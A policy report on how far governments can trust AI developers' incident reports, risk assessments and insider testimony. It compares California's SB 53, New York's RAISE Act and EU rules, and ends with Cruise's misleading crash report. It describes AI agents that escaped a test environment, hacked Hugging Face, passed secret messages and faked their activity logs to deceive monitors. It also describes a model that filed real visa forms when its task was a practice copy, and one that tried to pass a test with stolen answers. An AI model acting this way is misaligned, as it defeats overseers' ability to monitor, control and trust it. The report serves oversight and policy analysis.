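# AI developers' own reports and insider testimony as evidence of danger

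## Why governments depend on what AI developers say

AI developers are companies that train artificial intelligence models and offer them to the public or to other businesses. A few of them, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), build the most capable models. These models can now work as agents, pursuing a goal for hours by writing and running software, browsing the internet and taking other actions without a person approving each step. Agents sometimes do things nobody asked for. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, mentions agents that broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems, tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and hacked at least one major technology company.

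Governments want to know how often this happens and how bad it could get, but most of the evidence is inside the companies. A developer usually runs its newest models internally before releasing them, when outsiders cannot try them. The logs of an agent's instructions and each step it took stay on the developer's machines. Most of the people who can read those logs and explain what went wrong also work for the developer. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, describes California's AI safety law as trusting the companies to manage risk, and notes that they hold much of the technical expertise. Some of the report's own contributors have since joined developers, with one writer moving to Anthropic and one adviser to OpenAI. Another writer has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives AI incident reports.

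According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents not only from AI firms but also from the businesses that agents had breached, independent researchers and government evaluators. However, a victim tends to see only part of what happened. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, Hugging Face could examine the intrusion on its own servers. An investigator would need OpenAI's logs to learn what instructions the agents had and what else they had done. GovAI also asks lawmakers to require more reliable "agent attribution" (ways of tracing an agent to whoever runs it), which suggests that some victims cannot tell whose agent attacked them.

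### Four kinds of evidence

A voluntary disclosure is a statement that the law did not require the company to make. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form and submitted that instead.

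A mandatory incident report is one that a law requires within a fixed time after a defined event. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days.

An internal risk assessment, or risk report, is a developer's written judgment of how dangerous its models are, with its evidence and reasoning. Anthropic publishes one. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. Catastrophic risk here broadly means the risk of mass casualties or very large damage from a single incident.

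Insider testimony is what a developer's current or former employees or contractors say about it on their own behalf, in public, to officials or under oath. Several whistleblowers had given such testimony by September 2026.

Voluntary disclosures, mandatory reports and risk assessments are all self-reports, because in each the developer describes its own systems. An insider does not speak for the company, but usually knows the facts only because the company gave them access.

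Different jurisdictions can classify the same incident differently. OpenAI notified European Union authorities of the Hugging Face breach, while California officials said that it did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, as GovAI points out. The US federal government was still working out how developers should report incidents to it. After the visa disclosure, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Days later it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a disclosure process. The next day, three federal agencies published practices for handling incidents, which Hoefer describes as voluntary.

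### Emergency findings and their two errors

An emergency finding is a formal decision by a government body that the facts justify using emergency powers. An official must find that something has happened, or is about to, before they can order a company to act.

A bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July 2026 gives an idea of how this might work for AI. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and then determine whether a "covered incident" had occurred. The term covers any of the following, if it happens outside structured testing:

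- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a system's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario" arises, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

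The Secretary could then order the company to take proportionate measures, up to shutting the system down. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Violating the emergency provisions could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

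Deaths and nine-figure losses would be hard to hide, but concealment from a monitoring mechanism would probably show up first in the developer's own records, as would many cases of sabotage or loss of control. The bill would give the company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The company would have an explicit duty to preserve the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and telemetry only after the Secretary issued an order, and an audit would then have to confirm that it had obeyed. Before the order, the Secretary could investigate and take sworn testimony, but the bill does not require either, so the Secretary could make the finding based only on what the company said. The exclusion for structured testing adds to the difficulty. Anthropic's model was under test when it filed real visa applications. Anyone deciding whether this happened "outside" the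 test would need to know how the test worked, and Anthropic knows that best.

A mistaken finding could lead the official to halt a system that posed no serious danger, or to fail to act on a real one. Both errors are harmful. Businesses and public services increasingly depend on these models, and Lieu's bill directs the Secretary to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Ziosi describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers, in which acting too early risks entrenching policies that do not work and acting too late could leave society exposed.

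How sure an official should be before acting depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the harm it would do if nobody stepped in, and C the harm an unnecessary shutdown would do. Assume, generously, that a shutdown would prevent L completely. The expected harm is then pL from waiting and (1 − p)C from acting, so acting is better whenever p is greater than C/(C + L). If L is 99 times C, the threshold is 1%.

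Senator Bernie Sanders made a similar argument when he called AI a national emergency on the Senate floor at the start of December 2026. He accepted that experts' fears might be misplaced, but said "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). But a 1% threshold is very easy to reach. An official who acted on every warning that just cleared it would be wrong about 99 times in 100, and companies and the public would probably stop cooperating long before the hundredth warning. A low threshold therefore makes the quality of the evidence more important, because a modest change in how far the official trusts a company's statement can determine whether the official acts.

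Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell whether a government made either error. In June 2026, the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within days of their release. The order forced a shutdown of the models after officials had reportedly found ways around their safeguards, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). By 30 June the department had reviewed the matter and lifted the restrictions, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). That sequence is equally consistent with a false alarm and with a real weakness that Anthropic and the government dealt with in the intervening weeks.

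### What governments could order in December 2026

The June order relied on export controls, an existing power over what American companies supply to foreigners. In early December 2026, US laws that would let a government halt AI development in an emergency were still mainly proposals. The statutes that California, New York and Illinois have passed centre instead on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute.

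Sanders's speech did not change this. Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can formally declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act. Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January.

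Other proposals are narrower. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On 19 November, three members of the House released an outline, not yet a bill, of a SAFE AI Act with emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The day before, California had published recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary on the House and California plans from the trade blog Bureau of AI, objects that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are standards of judgment, and that the published summaries do not specify what evidence would meet them. Lieu's bill is more exact about what counts as an incident,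 but it does not specify how much proof the Secretary would need either.

California may be the first to adopt a shutdown power. It would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly. The state can overrule a refusal only if it knows there is something to contain. The recommendations that propose the power would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and extend California's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees.

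### Weighing a statement

Anyone who has to rely on a statement about a dangerous AI system can ask what the speaker could know, what they stood to gain or lose by making it, and what others could check. The visa applications are a convenient case for these questions because the facts are simple and the harm was slight.

Anthropic was running the test, so it was in a position to know what its model had done. The model made the filings in May and August, but Anthropic did not disclose them until October. The dates alone do not show whether the company was slow to notice the filings or slow to disclose them.

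Anthropic had reasons both to keep the incident quiet and to report it. It was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and a story about a model filing government forms by itself might worry investors. But a company that reports its own failures can gain a reputation for candour, and somebody else might have found the applications in the government system. Other disclosures also serve as advertising, because a warning that a model is dangerous shows how capable it is.

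The State Department could check part of Anthropic's account. It had the applications, none of which it processed, and it said that nobody had compromised its systems. Its records could not show what the model had done on other websites, so the public had to rely on Anthropic, which reported several other unintended actions at the same time.

Outside reviewers can narrow this gap, but only if they can see more than the company chooses to show them. Bureau of AI observes that a reviewer who sees only a selection is external but not independent. Reviewers also have their own interests. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies will keep working with them. The Lost Coast Outpost article that quotes Saurous says the governor's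 expert panel suggested a possible remedy, in which state officials would assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own.

Courts have their own terms for these problems. Their rules govern trials, so an official making an emergency finding can generally consider material that a court would exclude, but a company challenging an order may well argue in the same terms.

Hearsay is a statement made outside the hearing and offered to prove that its content is true. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies, largely because the other side has had no chance to cross-examine the person who made it.

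A party admission is a party's own statement, offered against that party in a legal case, and the hearsay rule does not exclude it. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks. The state could offer OpenAI's published accounts as party admissions in that lawsuit, but OpenAI could not offer them on that basis in its own defence.

A statement against interest is one so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would make it only if they believed it was true. Courts can admit it when the speaker is unavailable to testify, on the theory that people seldom invent facts that hurt them.

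## Mandatory incident reports in California and New York

A company that discloses an incident voluntarily chooses what to report, when and to whom. California and New York have passed laws that limit this choice. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is usually called by its bill number, SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

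The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with findings that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Mandatory reports improve on this only if the law covers the important events and requires companies to include enough detail for others to check.

### Who must report under SB 53

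SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original run and later rounds of training. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but only large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law's penalties also apply only to large developers, so smaller ones face no fine under it for failing to report. This could matter because a well-funded startup can train a very large model before it earns enough revenue to count as large. SB 53 also does not apply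 where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
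- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Damage to intangible property counts, but a fall in the value of a company's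 shares does not.

These definitions leave out some events a government would presumably want to know about. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would not have to tell California unless someone was hurt as a result. The law's whistleblower chapter has a slightly wider definition, which also covers theft of weights that leads to property loss. SB 53 does not define "loss of control".

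### Deadlines and contents

Under SB 53, a developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. A developer that learns more after its first report may file an amended one but is not required to.

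The report has four parts:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model.

A company could probably fit a mandatory report into a paragraph, and it does not have to attach any logs. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what outsiders would have needed to know to judge how serious the attack on Hugging Face was: how hard it was to escape the test environment, what instructions and incentives the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. A short and plain statement could leave out all of this and still satisfy the law.

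Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a state reporting portal that accepts confidential submissions from members of the public as well as developers. A company attacked by an AI agent could therefore file its own account. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

### Confidential summaries of internal risk

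Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and give the state in writing, large developers must send the state their summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries could be the most valuable information the state receives, because models used internally often have fewer safeguards than the public versions.

SB 53 requires developers to summarise "any assessment" of risk from internal use, but sets no minimum standard for the assessment. A developer's framework must describe how it assesses and manages this risk, but the developer writes the framework. Arnold and Llerena warn that rules of this kind can reward a company for assessing its models less often or less rigorously, because it then has less to report.

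Within the Office of Emergency Services, only staff with a specific need to know may see the internal-use summaries. SB 53 allows the office and the attorney general to share incident reports and employees' reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. That provision does not mention the summaries, so a federal official considering an emergency finding might never see one.

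Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist or researcher cannot obtain them with a records request. Lawmakers reasoned that publishing the information could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. Those are sensible concerns, especially when a report describes an unpatched software flaw. But the exemption also makes mistakes in the reports harder to catch. Hugging Face, for example, could point out errors in OpenAI's account of the July attack only if it could read that account.

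### Penalties and false statements

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty in court. Violations include failing to report an incident, failing to publish or send a required document, and failing to follow the company's own framework. $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

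SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a company that honestly believed something false could still be liable if it had no reasonable basis for the belief.

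The ban makes lying riskier, which gives readers some reason to trust what developers say about catastrophic risk. The reason is modest, because the fine is small and the evidence of a lie would often be in the company's own files. The ban also covers only a few subjects. A company that understated how much data its agent had copied from a victim would violate SB 53 only if the understatement misled people about catastrophic risk or the company's framework, though other laws might still apply.

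### The Hugging Face attack under SB 53

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal hacking test had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. That month, Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the attack under SB 53's definition of a reportable incident.

The weights and loss-of-control categories do not apply because nobody was physically injured, even though OpenAI had lost control of its models in any ordinary sense. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. The attack looked more like the catastrophe category, since it was a cyberattack without human oversight, but the damage was far below $1 billion.

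The remaining question, deception, depends on three points. The first is whether the models used deceptive techniques to get around OpenAI's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable. The models had tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but one could also say that they had used every available means to solve the task. No public information showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

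Evidence that the agents had deceived their monitors came out in late August, when the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, recounts that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking a log clearly deceives whoever monitors the agent, so the deception part of the definition now looks much easier to meet than it did in July.

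The definition also excludes evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour in question. This exclusion is narrower than KQED implied when it reported that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, and it had tried to keep them off the internet. Arnold and Llerena also think the exclusion arguably does not apply. If it covered every safety test, developers would not have to report most of what their models did before release.

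The hardest requirement to meet is that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that the attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of mass casualties. Greater hacking ability makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability. But this part of the definition requires evidence of risk, not harm. SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control as two of the routes to catastrophe, and hundreds of agents had just done both at once while falsifying records. It seems reasonable to see this as evidence that a catastrophe had become more likely.

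SB 53 gives no baseline for "materially increased". A company that already believed its models could do this might argue that the attack demonstrated nothing new, while a company that had underestimated its models would have to report. More generally, Arnold and Llerena note that officials often cannot tell whether an event involved deception or increased risk until they have the details that a report is supposed to provide.

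### The dispute over the threshold

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He said this before METR and Redwood published their findings about the faked logs. In a later statement to Mission Local, the office said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but this incident differed from an ordinary one because the company's own software attacked someone else and then falsified the records.

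Wiener blamed Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill. He told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack because it offered several ways to trigger the state's involvement. Wiener has an obvious interest in defending his own bill. He also told KQED in July that its successor, SB 53, was still a strong law, though he did not consider the work finished. Newsom's office responded to the criticism by saying that SB 53 was meant to change as threats evolved.

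Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company's lack of safeguards led to the attack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). The state therefore considered the attack serious enough for a lawsuit but not for a mandatory report. A company can be liable for harm that it had no duty to report, so a lack of mandatory reports is weak evidence that no serious incidents have happened.

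### OpenAI's request to widen the law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. In a LinkedIn post, its global affairs team proposed requiring developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The company also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

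The Hugging Face attack would meet this definition without anyone having to show an injury or an increase in catastrophic risk. But the definition is still narrow. KQED describes another incident, which OpenAI disclosed the day before its Hugging Face announcement, in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-hosting site GitHub. That incident would not count unless the model could have exposed someone's confidential information. A model that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring without affecting another company would not count either.

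OpenAI may have asked for a tougher law partly because it needed to show regulators and investors that it took safety seriously, a month after its models had attacked another company. A tougher law could also hurt its competitors. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company called AI Squared, said the changes would push costs onto smaller developers and could create a "moat" around established ones. OpenAI had made a similar point when it opposed state rules in 2025, warning Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often could not. Kimura added that the protections might be necessary anyway. OpenAI's motives are a reason to read its wording carefully, but SB 53 has the gap whatever they are.

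The 48-hour deadline that the state recommended in November would not on its own have produced a report about Hugging Face, because it applies only to events that meet the reporting threshold. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident".

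### The Midas Project's allegation

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first prominent accusation that a company had violated SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. The accusation did not involve an incident report. Fortune (2026) reported that when a model poses a high cybersecurity risk, the framework calls for special protections to prevent the model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. According to the Midas Project, GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk threshold, but OpenAI did not appear to have put the protections in place before release.

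OpenAI said it believed it was complying with the law and disputed the group's reading of the framework. It said the wording was ambiguous and that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify it. A state official told Fortune that the department could not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

SB 53 makes a developer's framework enforceable, but the developer still writes it and can benefit from vague wording. The developer can also revise the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Still, the Midas Project could make a specific accusation, and OpenAI had to answer it publicly, because the framework and the safety report were both public. Outsiders cannot use a confidential incident report in this way.

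### What is known about reports filed so far

By early December 2026, California had not published how many critical safety incident reports it had received. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was no secret that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds for incident reporting when it passed.

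The first official figures should come from an annual summary that California's Office of Emergency Services will send to the Legislature and the governor. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's list of required agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will contain only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents the office has reviewed, and the office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

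If the summary shows few reports or none, it will be hard to interpret. It could mean that the models were behaving well, that they were misbehaving in ways that fell below the threshold, or that companies were not reporting. The Hugging Face attack shows that misbehavior below the threshold does happen. A single report in the deception category would be more informative, because a developer would have concluded that one of its own models had deceived it and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

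### New York's RAISE Act

New York originally planned to require more. The text that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required developers to report "safety incidents", which included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested and the critical failure of technical controls. Such an event had to be reported even if nobody was hurt, as long as it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm". The attack on Hugging Face would have fitted this description fairly easily, though OpenAI could have disputed whether it demonstrated an increase in risk.

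Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and on 27 March 2026 she signed the amended version, which borrows much of its wording from SB 53. It replaces "safety incident" with California's "critical safety incident" and uses the same four categories. Arnold and Llerena write that Illinois has also adopted that definition in its law, SB 315. The Hugging Face attack would therefore raise the same difficulties in all three states.

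The law firm Cooley describes the other changes in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. Lawmakers removed the original act's ban on releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, its requirement for an annual independent audit, and its protections for employees and contractors who report safety concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. But they made the act stricter in two ways, lowering the threshold for mass casualties from 100 people to more than 50 and requiring developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

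New York's ordinary deadline remained at 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* that a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning facts sufficient to support a reasonable belief that one has. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, and a company might argue that it had not discovered one until its lawyers decided that the event qualified. New York's wording leaves less room for that argument. An investigator could compare the date of a report with internal messages and alerts to see when the company knew enough.

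In New York, reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already regulates cybersecurity at financial companies. They must contain the same four items as in California, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk information. But the department has broad authority to write rules, including the power to consider additional reporting requirements, so it might be able to ask for logs or an explanation of what went wrong without a new law. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable authority. It is less certain that the New York department could also use its rules to cover incidents outside the four categories.

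Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the department before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They must also pay a share of the new office's costs. The statement identifies the company, certain owners and a contact for government inquiries. A developer that fails to file or correct a statement can be fined $1,000 a day. The department can pass incident reports to other government bodies, including the attorney general, who enforces the act. Private citizens cannot sue under it.

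| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports incidents | Frontier developers | Frontier developers whose models have a link to New York |
| What they report | Critical safety incidents | The same four categories |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
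| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule agreed with the regulator |
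| Regulator's power to add requirements | Very limited | Broad |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Whistleblower rules specific to frontier AI | Yes | No |
| First annual summary | Due 1 January 2027 | Due 1 January 2028 |

Regulators in both states can let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead. New York would still receive a copy of each report, but California might not. Federal law could also override both statutes. The White House has urged Congress to pass such a law, and an executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

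### The European Union's serious-incident duty

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and the Commission has been able to enforce its rules for these models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets deadlines for companies that sign it. After learning that its model was involved, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until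 it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must eventually cover the chain of events and the root cause, which is far more than California requires. A cybersecurity breach also counts even if nobody is injured, and Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face attack was reportable in Europe, although similar incidents in future may not be. The code states that reporting a serious incident is "not an admission of wrongdoing", but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it is not yet clear whether this principle will hold in practice.

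## Cruise's incomplete crash report and the record of under-reporting

Incident reports under SB 53 are confidential, so outsiders cannot compare one with what the company knew when it filed. They can make that comparison for an October 2023 crash report that Cruise sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Cruise, which was owned mostly by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Its software was not a frontier model, but like developers covered by SB 53, Cruise had to report on its own system by a fixed deadline.

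Most of the detail comes from a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise and General Motors were its clients, and it did not interview the regulators. The review is therefore more reliable on what employees wrote to each other than on what officials saw in meetings.

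### What Cruise knew by morning

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over with the woman still underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023).

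The first news stories blamed Cruise and left out the other driver. Executives spent much of the night trying to correct this with a 14-second video that did not show the dragging.

Cruise was already receiving evidence of the dragging. A contractor had seen blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the car ended up. At 3:45 a.m., the director of systems integrity told a chat channel of 77 employees that the car seemed to have moved with the woman underneath. By 7 a.m., staff had the full 45-second video and had discussed the dragging at a crisis meeting of more than 100 people.

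Senior leaders also discussed it but decided not to change the company's public statement. Press staff kept telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after" hitting the woman. This was close to true, since the car did stop, but it then moved again.

### What each agency heard

In notes from a meeting to prepare for a 10:30 a.m. video call with NHTSA officials, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". Staff prepared an answer in case the officials asked about it, and planned to play the full video and wait for questions. During the call, the video cut out before the dragging. The officials did not ask about the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it.

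Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. and filed its written report an hour later. The paralegal who drafted the report said he did not know the pedestrian had been dragged, but the two lawyers he sent it to for approval knew. The edits changed "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding the dragging.

Cruise met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, at 11:30 a.m. The DMV maintains that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present recalled that the full video was on the screen, though the connection was poor. One Cruise employee agreed with the DMV, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Again, nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Quinn Emanuel heard second-hand that one participant said afterwards, "we dodged a bullet".

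Cruise phoned the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride-hailing and driverless passenger services, about the crash. The commission's analyst stated in a sworn declaration (California Public Utilities Commission, 2023) that Cruise had not offered her any video and had told her the car "immediately stopped". The caller remembered offering a video, and internal messages from before the dispute support his account, but he does not claim to have mentioned the dragging.

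At 3:30 p.m., Cruise showed the video to San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments, and this time it played properly. The officials noticed the second movement, watched the video as many as six times and asked about it. Cruise's staff confirmed what the officials had seen.

### How the omission came out

On 6 October, Forbes reported that the president of the city's Board of Supervisors had said the car dragged the woman. Cruise declined to answer the magazine's questions.

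A follow-up report to NHTSA was due a few days later. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident or the woman's condition. One replied that there was none, referring only to her condition, but the paralegal took the answer to cover both. Cruise therefore stated in the second report that there were "no updates". This was literally correct, because Cruise had known about the dragging before it filed the first report.

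NHTSA had by then seen the dragging in the video. The DMV learned of the dragging from NHTSA, as a DMV spokesperson told CalMatters (2023). The DMV obtained the full video on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October because of the car's behaviour and because Cruise had not disclosed the second movement, which the DMV treated as a misrepresentation about safety.

The Utilities Commission received the video on 19 October, after formally requesting information. In its written answer, Cruise said the car had tried to reach a "minimal risk condition" by pulling out of its lane, but did not mention that a woman was under the car. Cruise acknowledged the dragging in a blog post on 24 October, the day of the suspension, but did not add it to its crash report to NHTSA until 3 November, after General Motors pressed it to do so.

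### Penalties and intent

Cruise offered the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000 to settle the matter. A judge at the commission asked why it should not pay more, for example $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full details. Cruise agreed to that sum, $112,500, in June 2024, according to Claims Journal (2024). In September it agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, and in November to a $500,000 criminal fine.

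These payments come to about $2.1 million, but the suspension probably hurt Cruise more. Within two months, the company had paused driverless service in every city, recalled 950 vehicles and announced that it would cut 24% of its staff.

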